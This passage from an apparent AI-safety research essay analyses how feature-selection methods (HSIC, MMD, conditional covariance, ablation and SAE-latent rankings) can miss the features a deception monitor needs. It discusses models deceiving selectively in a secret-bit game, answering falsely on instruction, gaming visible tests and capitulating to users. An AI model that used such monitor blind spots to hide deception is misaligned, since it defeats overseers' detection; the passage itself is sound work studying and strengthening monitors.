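A wider kernel helps here too. By default, Song and colleagues scale each feature to unit variance and set g to 1/(2d), where d is one less than the number of features remaining, so the kernel is wider for larger sets. For eleven features, this gives g = 0.05. At that width, the set with the highest HSIC contains the strong feature and nine of the ten weaker ones, and its accuracy is only a fraction of a percentage point below that of the full set. The theorem still applies, because for any fixed width there are other strengths at which the search drops a needed feature.

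### Limits on the number and size of the weights

Builders often decide in advance how many features to keep. If they ask for exactly two and only X₁ and X₂ are available, they get both, whatever the kernel. Backward elimination works this way, since each step compares sets of equal size. But Song and colleagues' formal definition also allows smaller sets, and under it X₁ alone would still be selected.

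Fixing the number of selected features does not help if other features can take X₂'s place. Suppose the model also contains an exact copy of X₁. With the kernel e^(−z), X₁ and its copy have an HSIC of 0.320, compared with 0.250 for X₁ and X₂. The search would therefore choose the copy second, although it adds no information. Even a latent that never fires on the data would be chosen over X₂, because adding a constant leaves HSIC at 0.314. This is a serious problem for language models, where Boxo and colleagues found dozens of directions that encode the same concept.

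Continuous weights can make the problem worse. Suppose the sum of the squared weights is limited. The best solution reaches the limit, because L always grows with β₁. The term φ(4β₁² + 4β₂²) is then constant, so L can only be raised by moving weight from X₂ to X₁. X₂ therefore gets a weight of zero whenever D₂ is smaller than D₁, even if the strengths are 0.79 and 0.80, and however wide the kernel is. A limit on the sum of the absolute weights has the same effect. The tanh rule applies again only if each weight has its own limit, because raising the weight on X₂ then doesn't require lowering the weight on X₁.

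Liu and Ruan state that their counterexamples do not extend to HSIC-Lasso. Like a linear kernel, that method adds the features' similarities, so a noisy second feature does not shrink the first one's contribution. In the two-feature example with g = 1, its solution gives both features a positive weight when the penalty λ is below about 0.136. A heavier penalty would remove X₂, but the builder can see and control the penalty.

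### The same fault in maximum mean discrepancy

Some methods select features by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a kernel measure of how far apart two distributions are. For a monitor, these would be the distributions of the features over deceptive and honest texts. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the first group, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them. Song and colleagues showed that, with a suitable label kernel, selecting features by HSIC is nearly equivalent to selecting them by MMD. When the labels are balanced and the label kernel is yy′, squared MMD is exactly four times HSIC. In the two-feature example, squared MMD is 1.26 for X₁ and 1.00 for the pair, so maximising MMD drops X₂, just as maximising HSIC does.

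In 2024, Liu and Ruan said they would discuss the consequences for MMD in a follow-up paper, which does not seem to have appeared. But they had already published much of the answer in *A Self-Penalizing Objective Function for Scalable Interaction Detection* (2020), which studies a family of dependence measures that includes MMD with a Gaussian kernel. Using a very similar example with binary features, they showed that strong features can keep weaker ones out of the selected set, an effect they call masking. They also proved that for some distributions no local optimum contains all the needed features. Running the search from many starting points and combining the results would not find them all either.

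Two later methods show how this problem can arise in practice. Wang, Dey and Xie (2023), in *Variable Selection for Kernel Two-Sample Tests*, choose at most d variables and require their squared weights to sum to 1. If they only maximised MMD with a Gaussian kernel, the argument about squared weights would apply directly, and X₂ would get a weight of zero even when d is 2. But their method also subtracts a penalty for the variance of the estimate, which could change the outcome. They also have a different purpose, which is to establish whether two datasets differ at all, and one strong variable may be enough for that.

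Mitsuzawa, Kanagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Variable Selection in Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Interpretable Distribution Comparison*, aim to find every variable that distinguishes two distributions. They prove that maximising MMD gives zero weight to redundant variables, meaning those that have the same distribution in both groups and are independent of all the others, provided their values vary. This does not guarantee that the search keeps every useful variable, and they leave the conditions for full recovery to future work.

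Their main experiments used 20 variables, of which 2 distinguished the groups, and their methods generally struck a better balance than the alternatives between finding the right variables and avoiding wrong ones. However, in each of the six settings, the 2 variables differed between the groups in the same way and by the same amount. Masking is mildest when features are equally strong, so these results provide little evidence about features with unequal strengths, such as 0.8 and 0.6.

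### Recovering the dropped features

As a remedy, the 2020 paper also proposes repeating the search on reweighted data. After each search, Liu and Ruan weight every example by the probability of the other label, given the features selected so far. This gives more weight to examples whose labels those features predict poorly.

In the two-feature example, the first search selects X₁. Of all texts, 45 per cent are deceptive with X₁ on and 5 per cent are honest with X₁ on. Reweighting gives these deceptive texts a weight of 0.1 and these honest texts a weight of 0.9, which brings each group to 4.5 per cent of the original total. The texts with X₁ off are balanced in the same way, so X₁ no longer carries information about the label. The relation between X₂ and the label is unchanged. With the kernel e^(−z), a second search gives an HSIC of zero for X₁, 0.177 for X₂ and 0.090 for the two together,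 so it selects X₂. After one more round of reweighting, no dependence remains and the procedure stops with both features selected.

Liu and Ruan prove that, with unlimited data, this procedure always ends with a sufficient set. If the needed features are independent of the irrelevant ones, it also selects no irrelevant features. Independence is a strong condition, and it probably fails for a language model's activations, where features are often correlated.

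The procedure also becomes harder with each round. It needs an estimate of the label's probability given the features selected so far, and errors in that estimate carry over into the weights. The effective number of examples also shrinks, roughly in proportion to the variation in the label that remains unexplained. In the two-feature example, selecting X₁ reduces the effective number to 36 per cent of the original. With one strong feature and ten weaker ones, the search at g = 1 would pick the strong feature first and then the others two at a time, so it would need six rounds on less and less data.

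Another option is to minimise prediction error instead of maximising dependence. In *A Compositional Kernel Model for Feature Learning*, Ruan, Liu and Jordan (2025) give each feature a weight, then fit the weights together with a flexible function that predicts the label from the weighted features. They minimise the average squared error plus λ times a penalty for functions that are not smooth. They prove that the best solution keeps exactly the needed features if λ is small, the features have some power to predict the label's average, and the irrelevant features vary and are independent of the needed ones. In the two-feature example, the method would keep both features. With a large λ, it may drop needed features too.

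The guarantee assumes unlimited data and applies to the global optimum, which an optimiser may not find because the problem has many local optima. Ruan and colleagues show that at these local optima, a Gaussian kernel responds only to linear relations between a feature and the label. A latent that takes the values 0 and 2 on deceptive texts and 1 on honest ones has no linear relation to the label, so a search that starts with all weights at zero could get stuck there. A Laplace kernel based on the sum of absolute differences responds to any relation between a single feature and the label's average.

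## Features that matter only in combination

In the counterexample to HSIC maximisation, each feature predicted the label fairly well on its own. Other features don't help predict the label on their own but improve a prediction when combined with others. Any dependence score computed on one feature at a time is zero for such a feature, because the feature alone has no dependence on the label.

*An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) illustrates two ways a variable can be useful only in combination with another. Two variables can separate the classes together when neither does so alone. A variable with the same distribution in both classes can also improve the separation that another variable gives.

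### XOR

Let X₁ and X₂ be independent features that are +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the label be their product, Y = X₁X₂. The label is +1 when the features agree and −1 when they differ, a pattern called XOR ("exclusive or"). If we know only X₁, the label is still equally likely to be +1 or −1, because it also depends on X₂. Each feature is therefore independent of the label, although the pair determines it.

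The game with a secret bit has this structure. If the bit and the recipient (ally or rival) are each coded as ±1, the prescribed answer is their product. When allies and rivals are equally common, neither the bit nor the recipient alone predicts the answer.

With balanced labels and the label kernel yy′, HSIC is the average of k(x, x′)yy′ over pairs of texts, as follows from a formula in Liu and Ruan. In XOR, yy′ is the product of x₁x₁′ and x₂x₂′. The Gaussian kernel e^(−z) is also a product with one factor per feature, so the average splits in two. For each feature, two texts agree half the time, which contributes 1, and differ half the time, which contributes −e^(−4). This gives

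HSIC(X₁, X₂) = [½(1 − e^(−4))]² = 0.241.

For X₁ alone, the second factor is just the average of x₂x₂′, which is zero, so its HSIC is zero too.

Forward selection therefore has no basis for choosing its first feature. X₁ and X₂ score the same as features unrelated to the label, so on real data the search starts with whichever feature scores highest by chance. If it happened to select X₁, it would then find X₂ easily, but that is very unlikely with 512,000 latents. Scoring every pair would take about 131 billion HSIC calculations and would still miss a label that is the product of three features.

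Backward elimination does better. Suppose the set contains X₁, X₂ and an irrelevant ±1 feature. The set's HSIC with the label is 0.123. Removing the irrelevant feature raises it to 0.241, while removing X₁ or X₂ lowers it to zero, so the search removes the irrelevant feature and keeps the pair.

Detecting an XOR pair gets harder as the starting set grows. With 1,000 features and the default kernel width of Song and colleagues, an XOR pair among 998 irrelevant features gives an HSIC of about 4 in 10 million. A single feature that matches the label 80 per cent of the time would give an HSIC about 360 times as large. With limited data, the search could easily discard one of the two XOR features in an early round.

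Exact XOR is probably rare, because it requires both features to be perfectly balanced. A less balanced version may be more worrying. If 90 per cent of the recipients in the game are allies, the bit matches the prescribed answer 90 per cent of the time and scores well, while the recipient is still independent of the answer and scores zero. A monitor that keeps only the bit is right 90 per cent of the time but wrong about every rival.

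Selecting the right pair is useful only if the monitor can combine the two features. A linear probe trained on a balanced XOR pair gives both features a weight of zero, because neither is correlated with the label. The monitor therefore needs a nonlinear classifier or a single feature that already encodes the combination. If the model has computed the answer, a later layer may well contain such a feature, and ranking features individually by their dependence on the label could then find it.

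### Suppressor variables

A feature that is independent of the label can also help a linear probe. Suppose one latent responds to both deception and fiction, and a second responds only to fiction. The four kinds of text below are equally common.

| Text | First latent | Second latent |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, factual | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, fictional | 1 | 1 |
| Deceptive, factual | 1 | 0 |
| Deceptive, fictional | 2 | 1 |

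The first latent averages 1.5 on deceptive texts and 0.5 on honest ones. On its own it classifies 75 per cent of texts correctly, because half of all texts have the value 1 and these are equally likely to be honest or deceptive. The second latent is independent of the label and averages 0.5 on both kinds of text. But the first minus the second is always 1 for deceptive texts and 0 for honest ones, so a linear probe with weights of 1 and −1 makes no errors.

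Statisticians call the second latent a suppressor variable. It carries no information about deception, but it shows how much of the first latent's value comes from fiction, so the probe can subtract that part. If no false alarms were allowed, the first latent alone would catch half of the deceptive texts, and the two together would catch all of them.

A builder who ranks latents by their difference in averages would discard the second latent before training the probe. A probe on raw activations avoids this problem because training can put weight on any direction. The lasso, a linear regression that penalises the sum of the absolute weights, also avoids it if it is fitted to all the latents at once with a light enough penalty. Fitting the lasso like this may be the most practical way to keep suppressors in a monitor that will use a linear probe anyway.

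Researchers who analyse brain recordings have dealt with the same problem. *Addressing Confounding in Predictive Models with an Application to Neuroimaging* gives a toy example in which two variables each separate groups poorly alone but perfectly together. It gives this as one reason the field moved away from testing each brain location separately.

Suppressors also make a probe's weights hard to interpret. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warn that a classifier can put large weights on channels unrelated to the brain process it detects. In the example above, the fiction latent has as large a weight as the deception latent, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the fiction latent represents deception.

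Their remedy is to multiply the weights by the features' covariance matrix and divide by the variance of the probe's output. In the example, this turns the weights (1, −1) into (1, 0), so the suppressor's value becomes zero. The new values depend on each feature's covariance with the probe's output, so they are another marginal measure. They help explain where a signal appears, but a builder who used them to choose features would again leave out the suppressor.

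Haufe and colleagues make a similar distinction between a surgeon, who needs to know where a brain function originates before removing tissue, and someone building a brain-computer interface, who needs to extract a signal accurately. Someone building a monitor may want both, but can't rely on one ranking for both.

### Linear and radial kernels

Linear-kernel HSIC adds up the features' squared covariances with the label, so a search without a size limit never drops a feature that is correlated with the label. But XOR pairs and suppressors add nothing to the sum, so a search with a size limit will choose any feature with even a slight correlation ahead of them.

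A radial kernel, such as the Gaussian, depends only on the distance between two points. It can detect an XOR pair at any width, but it can also drop a weaker feature because a stronger one is present, as a narrow Gaussian does. A linear kernel keeps the weaker feature but misses the XOR pair.

Whether a Gaussian kernel keeps a suppressor depends on the kernel's width. The table compares the suppressor example with the earlier counterexample, in which two features match the label 90 and 80 per cent of the time. All features have unit variance, and the kernel is e^(−gz), where a smaller g means a wider kernel.

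| Example | g | HSIC of first feature | HSIC of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample | 1 | 0.314 | 0.250 |
| Counterexample | 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.138 |
| Suppressor | 1 | 0.125 | 0.214 |
| Suppressor | 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.061 |

In the counterexample, the narrow kernel keeps the suppressor and drops the weaker feature, while the wide kernel does the reverse. With a wide kernel, HSIC depends mainly on covariance, and the suppressor has no covariance with the label. With a narrow kernel, HSIC depends mainly on whether two texts match exactly. The suppressor helps here because honest fiction and deceptive factual texts have the same value on the first latent, and the suppressor distinguishes them.

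The search keeps the suppressor if g is above about 0.305, and keeps both features of the counterexample if g is below about 0.318. Only a very narrow range of widths works for both, and with slightly different numbers no width would work, so tuning the width is not a general solution.

A polynomial kernel such as (1 + x·x′)² is a partial compromise. Its HSIC adds up the squared covariances of the label with single features and with products of two features, so it never drops a feature correlated with the label, and it detects XOR. It still misses products of three features, and if the features are centred at zero, the suppressor above adds nothing to the score. HSIC-Lasso misses XOR pairs and suppressors even with a Gaussian kernel, because each of these features on its own has zero HSIC with the label.

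### Selecting by conditional dependence

The remedy in all of these examples is to check what information about the label the features outside the set could still add. The aim is a set S such that, once its features are known, the label is independent of all the others.

Chen, Stern and colleagues (2017), in *Kernel Feature Selection via Conditional Covariance Minimization*, turn this into a score. For a numerical label, it is equivalent to the smallest average squared error that any function of the chosen features can achieve,

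Q(S) = E[(Y − E[Y | X_S])²],

and the best set of a given size is the one with the lowest Q. With a characteristic kernel on the features, they prove that adding features never makes Q worse. For a yes-or-no label, Q(S) is as low as for the full set only if the label is independent of the remaining features given S. HSIC lacks both of these properties.

With labels coded as ±1, Q starts at 1 when no features are known and is 0 for perfect prediction.

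| Example | First feature | Second feature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Suppressor | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| XOR | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In each case the pair has the lowest score, so the search keeps both features. The search also avoids duplicates. In the counterexample, adding an exact copy of the first feature would leave Q at 0.36, so a search for the best two features would choose the second feature instead.

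Chen and colleagues built on kernel dimension reduction, a method from Kenji Fukumizu and colleagues. The method looks for a few directions, rather than a subset of existing features, that make the label independent of everything else. This may suit raw activations better, because their individual coordinates may not mean anything on their own, while choosing a subset makes more sense for SAE latents.

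The guarantee concerns prediction only. It does not show that the model uses the selected features.

Sometimes there is also no unique set to find. Ruan and colleagues point out that if two features are identical and either one is enough, then neither is indispensable, and no sufficient set is contained in all the others. Two runs of the same method might therefore return different near-copies that predict equally well, so a latent's absence from the result does not show that it is irrelevant.

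### What the guarantee costs

To estimate the score from n examples, Chen and colleagues minimise

yᵀ(G + nεI)⁻¹y,

where y is the list of centred labels, G is the centred table of similarities computed from the chosen features, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small constant that keeps the inversion stable. The inverse is what makes this a measure of prediction error. HSIC with the label kernel yy′ uses yᵀGy, which needs no inversion.

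Inverting an n × n table takes on the order of n³ operations, while HSIC takes about n². With 10,000 texts, scoring each candidate set by inversion therefore takes roughly 10,000 times as many operations as HSIC. Backward elimination scores millions of sets, so a builder would probably have to shortlist the latents first. Shortlisting by marginal ranking would drop the features that this method is supposed to recover. Liu and Ruan describe the choice between the two approaches as a tradeoff between computational effort and the ability to recover all the important variables.

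The method also needs more data as the set of features grows. Twenty on-off features have about a million combinations, and most wouldn't appear in a few thousand labelled texts. Chen and colleagues prove that the best set according to the estimate approaches the truly best set as the number of examples increases, but this result doesn't give the number of examples a particular monitor would need.

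A better score does not make the search easier. In the XOR example, Q is 1 with no features and 1 with either feature alone, so forward selection has no basis for adding either one, just as with HSIC. Backward elimination can find the pair, but it has to start from a large set of features, where estimation is hardest.

### Learning the weights by gradient descent

Giving each feature an adjustable weight avoids testing subsets one by one. The search can start with all weights above zero and follow the slope of the objective, changing every weight at once.

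Jordan, Liu and Ruan (2021), in *On the Self-Penalization Phenomenon in Feature Selection*, studied this for two objectives. One is kernel ridge regression, the penalised prediction error that Ruan and colleagues also minimise. The other, for balanced labels, is HSIC with its sign reversed. They proved that if a search using the second objective starts with every weight above zero, it will very probably reduce the weights of all irrelevant features to exactly zero and keep at least one relevant feature. The proof assumes that the irrelevant features are independent of the relevant ones, or nearly so.

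The phrase "at least one" is consistent with the counterexample, in which HSIC keeps only the stronger feature. To recover all the relevant features, Jordan and colleagues repeat the search on a sequence of modified objectives. Their proof for ridge regression assumes that the weights start at zero and that at least one feature predicts the label on its own. In their experiments, ridge regression also removed the irrelevant features when the label depended only on interactions, as long as all the weights started above zero.

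For ridge regression, the global optimum keeps all the needed features under the conditions described earlier, including a small penalty λ. A search that stops short of this optimum does better with a Laplace kernel, which is based on absolute differences, than with a Gaussian one. Both kernels can approximate essentially any relation between features and label, but Ruan and colleagues attribute the better results to the kernels' different slopes when the weights are zero.

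Suppose all weights are zero and the search can raise the weight of feature i. With a Laplace kernel, the slope of the objective depends on the average of yy′|xᵢ − xᵢ′| over pairs of examples. This average is negative whenever the label's average varies with the feature, and raising the weight then improves the objective. With a Gaussian kernel, the slope is always zero, and the leading change depends on the average of yy′(xᵢ − xᵢ′)². For balanced labels, that average equals −2E[YXᵢ]², which is zero unless the feature is correlated with the label.

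For the latent that takes the values 0 and 2 on two deceptive texts and 1 on two honest ones, the average with absolute differences is −0.25, so a Laplace search starts to raise the latent's weight. The average with squared differences is zero, because the squared distance of 4 between the two deceptive texts cancels the four squared distances of 1 between deceptive and honest texts.

Neither kernel can detect XOR when the search starts from zero weights. Ruan and colleagues prove that once X₂ has a positive weight, a Laplace search with a small enough λ will also raise the weight of X₁. For XOR, the ridge objective is exactly λ/(λ + m), where m is the HSIC of the weighted pair. With λ = 0.01 and both weights at 0.1, the objective falls from 1 to 0.55 with the Laplace kernel, but only to 0.96 with the Gaussian. Starting with weights above zero therefore helps both, but the objective is much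 flatter where the Gaussian search begins.

With a Laplace kernel and a small enough λ, Ruan and colleagues also prove that within any bounded region, every point where the search can stop includes all the features that predict the label on their own. This guarantee is much stronger than the one for the Gaussian kernel, but it assumes that the relevant features are independent of one another. They are correlated in both the suppressor example, where both latents respond to fiction, and the HSIC counterexample, where both features track the label. The guarantee for the global optimum requires only that the relevant features be independent of the irrelevant ones, so it can still apply to these examples.

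The theorem about global optima can also fail to apply when features take only a few values. In XOR, the objective keeps improving as both weights grow, so no finite pair of weights is best. Capping the weights fixes this in XOR, and the best capped solution still uses both features. SAE latents are zero on most tokens and often correlated with one another, so they fit the assumptions poorly. The 2025 results also describe the points where a search can stop, but don't predict which one it will reach. They give a good reason to try a Laplace kernel and to start with all weights above zero, but they don't guarantee that a monitor built this way would find every latent it needs.

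## Probe features that can be read but are not used

All the selection methods described so far judge features by how well they predict a label, which does not show whether the model uses them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes between the information that someone could decode from an activation, which is all a probe measures, and the part of it that later computations actually decode.

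Suppose a model stores the answer to a yes-or-no question twice, in features A and B that always have the same value, and its output depends only on A. A second model is identical except that its output depends only on B. Recording A, B, the label and the output gives the same data for both models. HSIC, mutual information and measures of conditional dependence are all functions of these data, so they give the same result for both models, no matter how many texts are used. Changing only A would distinguish the models, because only the first model's output would change.

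Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compare this kind of situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same until someone brings a magnet near. In their language-model example, a layer's activations may predict refusal only because an earlier layer encodes something else that influences both the activations and the refusal.

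The argument is weaker when A and B are imperfect copies. If they differ on a few texts, the model's output on those texts may show which one it depends on, provided the builder has also recorded everything else that affects the output. The model's weights also determine which one the output depends on, and in a small enough network a person can read this directly from the weights.

### A network that adds three digits

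Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The network receives three digits i, j and k and computes three hidden units:

a = i + j, b = i + j + k, c = k.

The model's output is 0·a + 1·b + 0·c, which is the correct total. A probe can read i + j perfectly from a, and k perfectly from c, but neither unit affects the output.

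If the label is i + j, ranking the units by correlation puts a first, although a has no effect on the output. If the label is the output itself, b comes first with a correlation of 1, followed by a at 0.82 and c at 0.58 when the digits are independent and evenly distributed. Whether this second ranking reflects what the network uses cannot be confirmed from the data. Changing the output weights from (0, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 1) leaves all three units' values the same, and the network still returns i + j + k for every input. The ranking therefore stays the same, although a and c now produce the output and b has no effect. Conditional dependence does not help, because b alone predicts the output in both networks, and so do a and c together.

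Geiger and colleagues test such cases with an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, replace a unit's value with the value it has on another input, and look at the output. The table shows the results for the input (1, 2, 3) with replacement values from (4, 5, 6).

| Unit replaced | Output with weights (0, 1, 0) | Output with weights (1, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 6 |
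| a (3 becomes 9) | 6 | 12 |
| b (6 becomes 15) | 15 | 6 |
| c (3 becomes 6) | 6 | 9 |

Geiger and colleagues chose these weights by hand, so the example proves that a probe can be perfectly accurate on a unit the model does not use, but it does not show that training produces such units.

### Properties that a network encodes without needing them

Training seems to leave unneeded information in networks. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small sentence-encoding networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one experiment they kept only the roughly 70,000 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help the networks do the task. They then froze the networks and trained probes to tell past-tense sentences from present-tense ones.

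The probe was right 82.8 per cent of the time on one of these networks, and 82.9 per cent of the time on a network of the same design trained on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The results for singular and plural subjects were similar.

Much of this information came from the networks' starting word vectors, which had been shaped by earlier training on other text. In the simplest network, using random starting vectors instead reduced the probe's accuracy on tense from 83.7 to 60.1 per cent. But accuracy stayed above chance even in networks that started with random vectors and were trained only on past-tense pairs. Ravichander and colleagues also trained networks on artificial strings and inserted the letter c at random into half of them. The letter was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks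 encoded less of this irrelevant information, so a large language model may well encode a lot of it.

These experiments show that a network can encode a property it does not need, but not that the property has no effect. A network trained only on past-tense sentences might still respond differently to a present-tense one. Testing this would require intervening on its activations.

### Erasing a property from a language model

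In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) intervened in that way on BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They removed a property, such as part of speech, with the same repeated projection that Boxo and colleagues used on deception, until no linear classifier could predict the property noticeably better than by always guessing its most common value. They then had the model predict words from what remained, and compared how much its predictions worsened with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

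The table gives results for BERT's last layer, where the model originally predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly. The score is that high because the word was visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common value | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
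| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |

Elazar and colleagues erased six properties, one at a time, from a model's internal representations and measured how much its performance fell. A probe could read phrase boundaries well, but erasing them did no harm. Erasing part of speech did far more harm than removing random directions. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the harm from erasure was only 0.09. Six properties are too few to rule out a fairly strong relation, but the result for phrase boundaries shows that a probe can read a property well even when the model's performance doesn't depend on it.

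The finding applies to one layer and one task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for erasing random directions. They suggest that earlier layers may already have processed phrase boundaries before the last layer. A monitor that reads a late layer could therefore detect a feature that the model had already used in earlier layers, and ablating the feature at the late layer would have no effect.

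Builders often choose the layer where a probe works best, but the information may matter more at another layer. *LEACE* (2023) repeats the experiment on part of speech with a more exact way of erasing linear information. The erasure had only mild effects up to layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11, whereas probes read part of speech best at earlier layers.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, looked for the same gap between what a probe can read and what a model uses, in a task whose solution they knew. They trained two-layer networks to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could estimate the number of open brackets, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, but ablating the directions it read had no effect on accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching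 opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points. However, further interventions on the inputs to attention showed that information about the number of open brackets does help to direct attention. The ablation therefore shows that the model could do without these directions at the point where they were removed, but not that it never uses them.

### A truth probe split into SAE latents

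In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied which of the features that an accurate probe reads also affect the output of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements about subjects such as cities, inventors and Spanish words, told it to answer incorrectly, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". They used a probe designed by Lennart Bürger and colleagues, a direction w at layer 20 that separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

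An SAE with 16,384 latents splits the probe's score into one contribution per latent:

w·h ≈ Σᵢ zᵢ(w·vᵢ),

where zᵢ is the value of latent i and vᵢ is its direction in activation space. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the latents in two ways. The alignment ranking uses |w·vᵢ|, which is large if the latent points along the probe's direction or directly against it. The gradient ranking uses the average size of ∂M/∂zᵢ, where M is the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False". It estimates how much a tiny change in the latent would move the model towards one answer or the other.

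The two rankings had little in common. Twelve latents were in both the top 100 by alignment and the top 100 by gradient, and the overlap stayed between 11 and 14 per cent for lists of 16 to 200 latents. This overlap is far more than chance, which would give less than one shared latent in the top 100, but the rank correlation was only 0.10.

Tiwari and colleagues then ablated groups of latents by subtracting each one's contribution zᵢvᵢ from the activation, and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing 16 latents that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13 per cent of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 per cent. Removing latents that ranked highly only for alignment flipped 6 per cent, and removing random latents flipped 1 per cent.

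Several checks support this order. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the ablations had not simply broken it. The size of the change does not explain the difference, because the 16 best-aligned latents accounted for 13.9 per cent of the activation's length and the 16 shared latents for 5.7 per cent. Across five resamplings of the data, the average flip rates were 10.5 per cent for shared latents, 5.9 per cent for probe-only latents and 1.0 per cent for random ones.

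In the strictest check, the probe and the rankings were derived from half of the statements and the ablations were run on the other half. The rates were then 12.2, 8.5 and 1.0 per cent. The shared latents still had the highest rate, but it was only 1.4 times the next highest. This is a fairer measure of the gap than the headline comparison of 27 per cent with 6 per cent.

In a test on 800 statements, ablating the shared latents did not make the model honest. It changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. The model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements before the ablation, so about 80 of the 90 changes would have been from "True" to "False" even if both answers had been equally easy to change. Most of the consistency in direction, which Tiwari and colleagues take as a sign of causal control, can therefore be explained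 by how often the model had answered "True". The latents clearly influence the answers, but the experiment does not show that they are involved in deciding to deceive. The share of answers that changed also varied by subject, from 24 per cent for Spanish words to none for animal classes.

### The same probe with a better ranking

When Tiwari and colleagues projected the probe's whole direction out of the activation, 18.1 per cent of answers flipped, so the direction does affect the model. The alignment ranking was poor at finding the latents responsible, but another ranking based on the same probe was much better.

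Alignment ignores how strongly a latent fires. A latent with an alignment of 0.9 and a value of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the probe's score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and a value of 5 adds 1.5, yet ranking by alignment puts the first latent higher. Weakly active latents cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the best-aligned group removed more of the activation than the shared group did.

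Tiwari and colleagues gave every latent a weight between 0 and 1 to take activation into account. They fitted the weights so that the weighted contributions reproduced the probe's score, while penalising the total weight, and kept the 16 latents with the highest weights. The method resembles the lasso, but it fits the probe's score instead of the label. Only 3 of the 16 latents were also among the 16 best aligned. The table compares groups of 16 latents, with results averaged over five runs.

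| Latents removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both alignment and gradient | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Highest alignment | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Taking activation into account when ranking latents raised the flip rate from 6.1 to 17.6 per cent, almost as high as for the whole direction. The failure therefore came from one way of ranking latents, not from probes in general.

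The selection used only the probe and the recorded activations, not the model's answers. This is compatible with the argument about two copies, because passive data can help a builder find causal drivers, but the ablation was needed to confirm that they were drivers. The gradient ranking, which does use the model's output, did no better on its own than alignment, probably because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change and an ablation is a large one.

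Tiwari and colleagues describe the best-aligned latents as readouts, which affect the probe's score more than they affect behaviour. The second and third rows of the table fit that description, but the latents in the first row had the largest effects on both the probe's score and behaviour. A large effect on the probe is therefore not evidence that a latent is merely a correlate.

The study did not test the usual ranking of SAE latents by the difference in their averages. That ranking does depend on how strongly latents fire, so the 6.1 per cent for alignment is weak evidence of how it would perform. It might do better, but it does not use vᵢ and so does not account for what a latent adds to the activation.

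There may not even be a definite answer to which features a probe reads. Tiwari and colleagues also fitted a logistic-regression probe with different penalties on the size of its weights, and its accuracy on the training data stayed between 98 and 100 per cent. But of the 30 latents it weighted most with no penalty, only about 23 remained in the top 30 with a light penalty and about 4 with a heavy one. This would be expected if many latents carry nearly the same information, because the penalty then determines which of them get the weight.

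Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that their main results come from one model, one layer, one SAE and one task. They also tried a second probe, on the model Qwen3-8B, which detects code written to pass visible tests without solving the problem. The SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26 per cent of this probe's signal. Ablating the latents that seemed most important changed about a third of the probe's predictions on the reconstruction, but almost none on the original activations. No ranking of latents could have recovered the missing signal. Anyone choosing among an SAE's latents should therefore first check how much of the probe's signal the SAE preserves.

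### Directions with a weak but real relation to the label

A direction can also pass a significance test and still have no detectable effect on the model. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied capitulation, in which a model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one because the user objects. They asked eight models trivia questions and objected to their answers in several ways, for example by saying that an expert disagreed.

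To find a direction for capitulation, they took questions on which a model sometimes gave in and sometimes held firm, and averaged the difference between its activations in the two cases. They tested the direction on held-out questions and shuffled the labels within each question to estimate the scores expected by chance. In three models, they then projected the direction out at every layer and repeated the conversations with new questions.

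| Model | AUROC | Chance threshold | Capitulation before ablation | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 0.580 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 0.602 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 0.574 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

All three directions exceeded the chance threshold, but only the strongest had a detectable effect, reducing capitulation by about a quarter. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality, rather than its statistical significance, predicts whether its direction affects the model's behaviour.

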